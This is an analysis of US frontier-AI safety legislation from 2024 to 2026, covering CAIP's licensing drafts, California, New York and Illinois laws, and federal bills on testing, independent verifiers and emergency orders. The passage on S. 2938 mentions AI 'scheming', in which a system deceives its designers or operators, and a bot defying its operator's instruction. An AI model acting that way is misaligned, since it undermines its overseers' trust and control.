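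The label "Republican-friendly" was only partly right. Private auditors and the $1 billion exemption addressed common conservative complaints about bureaucracy and the burden on small firms, but the draft created a federal office that could keep a product off the market.

CAIP was also willing to split off a small portion of the bill or help write a compromise, and it did not insist on having its name attached. That was sensible for a group that cared more about the policy than the credit, but it meant that CAIP's ideas could have entered a bill without any public sign of where they came from. For offices that found even a portion too ambitious, CAIP offered a 2025 Action Plan with three smaller bills, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

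### What private auditors would add

A compulsory audit would have given auditors the bargaining power that evaluators lack when evaluation is voluntary, and the need for one remained after CAIP closed. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security.

Private firms can also pay technical experts more than the government usually does. CAIP's federal office would have been small because it would have reviewed audits instead of conducting them all. It would still have needed people who could recognize a bad audit, so Green-Lowe wanted special powers to recruit them and pay salaries not far below the market rate.

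The main weakness of this system is that the auditors might not be independent. In its announcement, CAIP called them independent but did not explain who would choose or pay them. If the developer did both, an auditor would have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis because banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and they gave many risky ones top grades.

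The small number of covered developers would have made this conflict worse. An auditor paid equally by three clients loses a third of its income if it offends one. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the FRONTIER Act would also let a developer choose its own verifier, but only from organizations that meet the Commerce Department's independence standards.

CAIP's draft gave the federal office the final decision if it thought an audit had been too lenient. The opposite case, in which an auditor refuses to certify a model that the office considers safe, is harder to resolve. As CAIP described the process, the developer needed an auditor's approval before it could get a permit, so the office could not simply overrule the refusal. The developer could add safeguards or look for a more agreeable auditor. To prevent developers from shopping for auditors, the law would have to make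 them disclose every failed or unfinished audit.

Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the evaluation methods auditors would need and a system for certifying assessors did not yet exist. If Congress had passed CAIP's draft in 2025, the office would have had to choose between delaying releases while auditors developed their methods and accepting audits that proved little.

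Dean Ball, a technology policy researcher, proposed a very different system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from tort lawsuits when customers misused their models.

A company that distrusted the certifiers could stay out of Ball's system and accept the usual risk of lawsuits, while under CAIP's draft it could not have released its model. If an auditor mistakenly certifies a model that then helps a customer commit a serious crime, Ball's protection could leave the victims without a claim against the developer. CAIP's draft would have kept the developer responsible for a catastrophe even after it passed an audit. That would have given companies less reason to welcome audits but more reason to fix problems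 the auditor missed.

Some critics rejected private governance of AI more generally. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* argues that it can work for most technologies but that AI is different. This criticism applied less to CAIP's draft than to Ball's plan because, under the draft, a public office would have made the final decision. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* later recommended almost the same combination, with federal licenses based on compulsory audits by approved independent auditors, though it does not attribute the idea to CAIP. Brookings wanted a neutral technical agency to set the audit standards, which would make it harder for auditors to compete by being lenient.

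### How CAIP ran out of money

In May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank, enough to last a little over a month. It was spending $133,000 a month, mostly on salaries and health insurance for ten people. The year before, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe had found it harder to hire good people than to raise the money to pay them, but then CAIP's funding fell by more than half.

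Green-Lowe listed eight organizations and individuals as having turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another of the eight, Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, disputed this. Its representative replied that Manifund had not spoken with CAIP before and offered to pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP could raise that much through the site.

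The appeal did not raise enough money. By June, CAIP could no longer pay its staff and had stopped most of its work. It still ran its network of student advocates and offered free, confidential comments on draft bills. It also kept its legal status so that it could reopen if donors returned.

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' preference for research. He estimated that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and that the major funders' teams had four people with academic research backgrounds for every political advocate. He thought these teams favored research because it was familiar. He also accused them of deciding by intuition. In an earlier job, he had helped run grant competitions for homeless services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. No AI safety funder gave him comparable scoring criteria.

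Other figures support part of this account. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former CAIP researcher roughly estimated that donors spent about $800 million a year on AI safety, of which $20 million, or 2.5 percent, went to direct advocacy. The likely range for that share was 1 to 15 percent. The tax rules for 501(c)(4) groups explain some of the imbalance.

But a general preference for research doesn't explain why CAIP closed while other advocacy groups survived. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress. When it rejected CAIP, it praised CAIP's policy work but doubted its political skills and said its lobbying record was not strong enough. Green-Lowe found this explanation too vague, and it did leave him guessing what record would have been sufficient. Still, Open Philanthropy was criticizing CAIP's performance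 rather than dismissing advocacy as a whole.

The former researcher at first held a view close to Green-Lowe's but moved away from it after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of them thought CAIP had hired too quickly, leaving it with people in unsuitable jobs and too little technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Larsen, the first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, he had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to return to research and writing. One departing team member gave similar reasons and added that they "were not excited about our team".

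Outsiders disagreed about what the rejections meant. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal warned that when every major funder has rejected an organization, the funders may have good reasons that they prefer not to publish. Another thought CAIP was probably the best use of additional money in the field and gave it $10,000.

Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal also suggested two less flattering motives for the funders. Hostile articles about the movement's donors might have scared some of them away from lobbying groups, and others had investments in AI companies or close ties to people who did. The reader who suggested the second motive was not confident that it had affected CAIP. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was a counterexample, since he had both invested early in the AI company Anthropic and supported CAIP.

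The evidence fits a combination of causes. Funders' preference for research kept money for advocacy scarce, so CAIP, which had a mixed reputation, had few alternatives when its main donors lost interest. CAIP's own mistakes better explain why it was among the groups that lost funding. The former researcher did not claim that better funding would certainly have produced results, and admitted that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved.

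### Should advocates write the whole bill?

While CAIP was closing, Green-Lowe published an argument that the AI safety movement had too many policy ideas and too few people turning them into legal text. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but, to his knowledge, nobody had properly worked out. They included an antitrust waiver that would let AI companies agree on safety standards, a crisis hotline between governments, and a clause committing companies to share enormous profits with the rest of humanity.

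His first reason for writing full bill text was that members of Congress and their staff have very little time. He estimated that a typical aide with several subjects to cover could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. An office can react to a finished three-page bill much more quickly than it can choose among the options in a long research paper. The advocates' wording doesn't have to be perfect, because congressional attorneys can correct it.

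Drafting also forces the writer to decide who will do what. Congressional offices often asked CAIP which Cabinet department would run its proposed agency. Employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, told CAIP that the institute did not regulate companies and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. Green-Lowe doubted that anyone would have discovered this reluctance by reading academic papers. CAIP eventually concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. The Romney bill proposed the same solution in December 2024, though Green-Lowe did not claim that CAIP had suggested it.

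Larsen had strongly supported requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, but CAIP never settled on a minimum amount, even after trying to draft a law. It would also have had to decide which harms the policy covered, how large the deductible could be, and who would pay if one disaster bankrupted the insurer. Unlike a research paper that recommends insurance, a statute must either answer these questions or name an official who will.

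Green-Lowe also saw value in detailed proposals that were not written as statutes. He praised a white paper from the Federation of American Scientists because it proposed a budget, staff numbers and an institutional home for a new early-warning office. Congressional attorneys could turn a plan that specific into a bill. He argued that charities wary of lobbying could also publish such papers, since tax law allows them to take a position if they present the facts fairly.

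One reader replied that the movement should have far more ideas than drafts, and that advocates should discard most policies before anyone writes a bill, because a few will do most of the good and some that look promising will prove useless or harmful. The reader, who was not a policy professional and called these judgments quick reactions, considered only four of the eleven policies clearly good, and one of those not urgent. The reader objected, for example, that visas for foreign AI researchers might help spies and that compulsory insurance might make companies more careless.

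Green-Lowe accepted much of this. He didn't mind the movement producing five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to it spending five or ten times as much effort on ideas as on drafts, because proposing something should be quick and drafting it is hard. He also knew of no organization whose job was to compare the ideas, choose the best and write them up. They still disagreed about how early to start drafting. Drafting can help filter ideas if it reveals which ones are unworkable, as it did with the choice of agency.

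If Congress passes a bad draft, it can do more harm than a bad paper. The former CAIP researcher noted that Congress has fully repealed, on average, less than one law per two-year session. That is a good reason to examine an idea carefully before promoting it. However, drafters can limit the danger with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless Congress renews it.

Experience with the bills of 2023 and 2024 gives Green-Lowe's argument only moderate support. The Romney group went from a two-page framework to an introduced bill, much narrower than CAIP's, in eight months. CAIP's complete draft was public for almost all of that time, but it never found a sponsor, and no public document shows that the senators used it. A senator who is already committed can get text written, and publishing a complete draft is not enough to win that commitment. Full text also gives opponents more to attack.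 Chilson could quote the clause that let the agency reissue a rejected rule after a 20 percent change, whereas a one-page framework has no clause that specific. This is partly an advantage for a group willing to revise, because it can use specific criticism to fix its draft.

After CAIP closed, the former researcher knew of no advocacy group still developing concrete legislation that could greatly reduce the risk. That had changed by 2026, when the Future of Life Institute was writing model bills for the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposed a federal regulator whose safety standards could become stricter but never weaker. The government could also intervene when those standards were not enough to address an imminent threat, subject to prompt court review. A congressional office that liked the plan would still have to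 turn it into a bill.

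## State bills written with safety groups, 2024 to 2026

While CAIP's drafts had no sponsor in Congress, other AI safety groups helped state legislators write bills. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, none of which requires a permit. Safety groups formally sponsored California's law and won changes to the one in Illinois, but their part in New York's is less well documented.

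In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop the bill and campaigns for it. Committee staff name the sponsors in their published analyses, so there is a public record of an advocacy group's role in a California bill, which there seldom is for a federal bill.

### SB 1047 and its sponsors

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group.

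Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel, said on a podcast that Wiener published a statement of intent in mid-2023 and then asked the groups to help him develop it. They provided "technical advising", Calvin said, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Brandon Gorrell (2024), writing for the online publication Pirate Wires, claimed that the Action Fund had effectively written the bill. The article is hostile, and its main evidence is Calvin's account, which doesn't go that far. Still, his account and the committee's list show documented influence, which CAIP never had for its model bills.

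The authorship of individual provisions is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, traces one provision, CalCompute, to Economic Security California Action. CalCompute was a public computing cluster for researchers and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

The Action Fund's role in the bill also led to an accusation of self-interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the required audits. According to Astral Codex Ten, he later gave away about $20 million in AI company equity to end the dispute.

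### What SB 1047 would have required

The version before the committee in April 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and others expected to match their performance. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If so, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not train or release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

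Several provisions of SB 1047 resembled CAIP's 2024 draft. Operators of large computing clusters had to check their customers' identities, liability was joint and several, and a developer that made a good-faith error could avoid penalties by reporting it and shutting off the model. But the bill reached this hearing a week before CAIP released its draft, so these provisions could not have been copied from the finished text.

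CAIP's draft and SB 1047 differed mainly in who decided whether a developer could begin training a model. CAIP's draft left that decision to a panel of officials, while SB 1047 let developers begin without anyone's approval if they could honestly certify the model as safe. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could ask a court to order a shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent.

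Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener narrowed the bill in August after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The final version covered models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. It replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models and required outside audits. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent danger was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

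Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody in the debate had wanted stricter rules for small models, since the bill's opponents had demanded that it exempt them. On a more charitable reading, Newsom wanted to regulate uses instead of models, though rules on use do little about a terrorist group that modifies a model in secret, the kind of case the bill's supporters had in mind.

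### SB 53: from safety duties to disclosure

After the veto, Dean Ball, the policy researcher who proposed private governance for AI, suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, roughly followed that approach. It began in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, as MultiState's *The RAISE Act* noted at the time. In July, Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

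Encode AI and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety legislation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor (Encode AI, 2025; California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

The sponsors' contribution to SB 53 is harder to isolate because the bill had other sources. Newsom had commissioned a report from three academics and policy experts, and the Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Wiener, announcing the bill, presented it as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently suggested that figure. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million for most of the duties.

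Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and that its safeguards sometimes fail. Under CAIP's 2024 draft, a panel would probably have refused a deployment permit. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its published safety framework and disclose a summary of its risk assessment, but does not forbid a release that the framework permits.

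SB 53 also left out the shutdown duty. The Assembly committee only wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model. The committee also added annual audits, starting in 2030 so that auditors would have time to build up their business, but the legislature removed them before final passage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, one-fiftieth of the first penalty in the example above, but it does not depend on whether anyone was harmed.

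### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Before Bores introduced it in March 2025, MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* reported that he was drafting a bill to revive some of the ideas in California's SB 1047 while answering its critics. Safety groups had worked on SB 1047, so they influenced the RAISE Act at least indirectly. An Encode executive publicly backed the act, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, but that doesn't show that Encode helped draft it.

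The legislature passed a fairly strong version in June 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) prohibits large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covers some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, which would have closed one route around the compute threshold.

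Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, which they did in a 2026 bill, S.8828. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the amended act as harmonizing directly with SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the Department of Financial Services that oversees developers but does not license models. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

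Sources disagree about when New York dropped its audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed the requirement, then lost it in negotiations that industry heavily influenced. But the June 2025 text contains no such requirement, so lawmakers had probably removed it before the vote. The California committee also believed that New York had passed an audit requirement and cited this as a reason to add one to SB 53.

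### Illinois and the return of audits

In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws but added an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance. The House passed the bill 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

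Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that no company in the country was accredited to audit frontier models (Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026)). A representative of the Secure AI Project answered that there were ways to audit them. Didech pointed to small specialist firms and the large accounting firms. An accounting firm can probably check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but judging whether those tests would detect a dangerous model takes much rarer expertise. Because SB 315 focuses on compliance, auditors can do useful work before that expertise is common, though a developer with a weak framework may still pass.

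Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* gives the clearest evidence of a safety group's influence on the text. Late amendments addressed concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. They clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. The article doesn't specify who sought which change. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill.

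SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers do not have to maintain a safety framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
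| Safety groups' documented part | Sponsored the bill and advised on its text | Sponsored the bill | Public support | Amendments answered a group's concerns |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
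| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the states left out

No version of these four bills required developers to get a permit before training or releasing a model, and none created a licensing agency. SB 1047's board would have set audit standards and updated the definition of a covered model, but could not have rejected individual models in advance. The bills also did not include the emergency powers to halt the industry or the felony penalties for training a model without permission that CAIP had proposed.

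The three enacted laws also lack the private right of action that CAIP wanted. Only the state attorney general can enforce each law's safety duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims can still sue for ordinary negligence, and they might use a developer's published framework as evidence of what the developer knew.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would still prohibit a large developer from using or deploying a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses the model only internally. But the developer would make the initial judgment about its own model, as under SB 1047.

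### Dean Ball's counter-draft

Ball drafted a complete federal statute that kept much of the states' approach to transparency but would have limited their power to go further. In the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, he argued that negligence law suits a fast-changing technology better than fixed rules or licenses, because courts can judge whether a company took reasonable care in each case, while legislators have to guess in advance which precautions will matter. He also warned that conflicting state rules would burden startups and open-source developers most.

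Under his draft, developers of chatbots that minors might use and that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish a document setting out how their models should behave. So would developers of language models designed mainly for children. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework that included the conditions under which they would stop training or deployment, but each company would choose its own conditions. The Federal Trade Commission could penalize companies that broke these rules.

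Ball's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the July 2025 wording of SB 53, including the phrase "damage to rights in money or property". His list of critical safety incidents nearly matches California's. Such similar wording is stronger evidence of influence than a shared policy idea, by the test applied to CAIP's drafts. It suggests that a bill sponsored by safety groups, or a common source behind it, shaped the main alternative to state regulation.

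In exchange for federal transparency, states would lose for three years the power to impose new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: pricing algorithms, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

Because disclosure includes safety assessments, the pause might have applied to the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. It is also unclear how the pause would have affected Illinois's audits. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2025, the pause would have lasted until the end of 2028, almost a year after those audits are due to begin. Illinois might have been able to require an audit but not its publication.

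No safety group appears to have published a detailed answer to Ball's draft. Their work in the states suggests that they would have accepted the published frameworks but found the rest too weak. The draft contains no whistleblower protections, sets no deadline for reporting incidents to the government and lets developers decide when to use outside evaluators. By contrast, the Secure AI Project defended audits in Illinois on the grounds that the public needs someone other than the developer to check the developer's claims. The experts Newsom convened gave the best reason for this view, which is that developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand their own models.

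One argument against the pause is that, if it had begun in 2025, it might have stopped states' experiments before any state could test audits. California and New York both considered audits and dropped them, and Illinois adopted them only in 2026. Ball could reply that companies would have borne the cost of every failed experiment.

### From state law to federal text

Developers release their models nationwide, so they have little reason to prepare a separate safety framework for each state. The law firm Crowell concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had essentially created a national framework. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lobbyists for some of the industry had urged Illinois lawmakers to help establish a "de facto" national standard.

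This makes the state laws an easy starting point for Congress. Their definitions have survived negotiations with the industry, and the largest developers already have to comply with at least one of them. CSIS found that legislators were drawing on the laws' common elements for a possible federal bill, and several later federal bills and company blueprints borrow from them. However, a federal law that copied SB 53 and preempted the states would abolish Illinois's audits, whereas copying SB 315 would extend them nationwide.

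## Federal bills on testing, audits, emergency orders and liability, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, members of Congress introduced four bills that partly overlapped with the CAIP drafts. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed outside verification and emergency orders, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a power to shut models down. Senator Dick Durbin joined Hawley on a liability bill. None of the bills would require developers to get a permit for a model, and none had become law by early December 2026.

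### A testing program in the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had asked for licensing in their 2023 framework, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to start a program to test them, partly in classified settings. The testers would have to try at least as hard to get around a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would.

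Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which could include source code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and the bill counts open-source release as deployment. A developer that deployed anyway would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The ban depends on whether a developer cooperates with testing, not on the results. A developer could submit its model, receive a report describing dangerous abilities, and release the model the next day. The department could recommend ways to contain the danger but could not enforce them. S. 2938 is weaker in this respect than the December 2024 Senate bill, which would have let an official prohibit a release.

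But it covers misalignment much better. The program would collect data on loss of control and on "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it. In 2024, MIRI had asked the Romney group to add risks of this kind, without success. Some of the definitions are very broad. If a customer service bot ignored its operator's instruction to keep answers short, that would technically count as a loss of control, because the bot behaved contrary to its instructions. This breadth does little harm while the definition only guides research, but it would cause trouble if a later law attached penalties to the definition.

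The senators postponed the decision on licensing. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The plan would also suggest whether the work needed a new office or a new agency, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware. The program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". CAIP had used nationalization as its example of how unprepared officials might overreact. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

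For supporters of permits, this means a delay of at least a year with no guarantee that permits will follow. But the test data could give Congress firmer grounds for a licensing law than it had in 2023. A later draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn also adopts the bill's structure. Its title on AI risk has section headings that match those of S. 2938, including "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties".

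### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of it dealt with jobs, education, research and cybersecurity. The part on frontier models closely followed California's SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. SB 53 has the same revenue threshold and deadlines.

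The draft added independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would have licensed them, with an authorized budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and this provision drew the most opposition. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "net-negative as written".

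The sponsors then rewrote the frontier provisions and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
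| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, plus a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages after retaliation | No provision |
| Emergency orders | No provision | Yes |
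| State laws | No rules aimed at model development, for three years | No new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, with no end date |

Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had helped develop SB 1047, described it as "meaningfully better" than the June draft. The FRONTIER Act blocks fewer state laws than that draft but blocks them permanently. It is unclear which laws it blocks. The act bars "new substantive obligations", which a court could read as sparing laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the act names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

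The act sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer must also hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough.

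King pointed out a gap in these tiers. A company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall into either of the two upper tiers, so a research company that spent $12 billion on AI but had no revenue would escape the IVO and would not even count as a large developer. King wanted either test to be sufficient.

Large developers would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, by filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. This somewhat resembles CAIP's permits, but the Under Secretary could not reject a registration on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company of this size could easily afford.

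Much of the act's language comes from California's SB 53. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also list nearly the same causes, down to the phrase "theft by false pretense". Encode AI and two other groups sponsored SB 53, so a federal bill now contains wording from a law they helped to develop. Their influence is documented, but Newsom's experts, legislators and companies also shaped SB 53, and nobody has shown who wrote these lines.

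The origin of the FRONTIER Act's spending test is less certain. CAIP's 2025 draft and Dean Ball's draft both set a $1 billion threshold, but Ball's is the closer match because only his counts spending over three years, as the Act does.

### How the verifiers would work

An organization applying to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Very large developers would have a year from the date the first IVO with room for a client was licensed.

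The developer would choose its IVO from those with a license and presumably pay it, since the developer must "retain" one, but the act does not set out the terms. The act is much more explicit about the yearly compliance auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. For IVOs, which have the more important job, the act leaves these matters to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

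An IVO would see far more than today's voluntary evaluators do, because the developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect its trade secrets, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limit on its access.

The IVO would issue reports at least every six months, sending each one to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on that response. By the thirtieth day, the developer would have to send the government a summary of the findings and the opinion. If new information later undermined a favorable report, the IVO would have seven days to file a correction.

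The FRONTIER Act's weak point is what happens after an assessment finds a problem. Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's model weights are poorly protected, and the developer promises to improve its security within a year, which the IVO considers too long. The Under Secretary would know about the disagreement and could order another assessment, but the act sets no penalty for leaving the weakness in place, unless the Under Secretary's rules add a way to compel corrective action. CAIP's 2025 draft would have let the federal office refuse a permit. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for stronger tools to make companies fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

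The standard that IVOs would apply is also looser than it sounds. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. An IVO could adopt a more cautious method in its plan, but a developer could argue that the law did not require it.

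The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified failed the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This immunity makes the business easier to enter, since few firms could insure themselves against a catastrophe. It also removes a reason to be thorough, and the remaining threat, losing a license, depends on how firmly the Under Secretary enforces the rule.

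### From a 72-hour referral to an emergency order

If an IVO determined that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model under Section 8 of the act. The table shows a hypothetical case in which everyone uses most of the time allowed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
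| March 1 | The IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| March 4 | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary |
| March 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| March 15 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| April 14 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 16 | The Secretary issues a final order, three days before the provisional one would lapse |
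| July 15 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The referral does not oblige the Secretary to act, and the Secretary can act without one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for 90 days each, if each renewal rests on a new finding.

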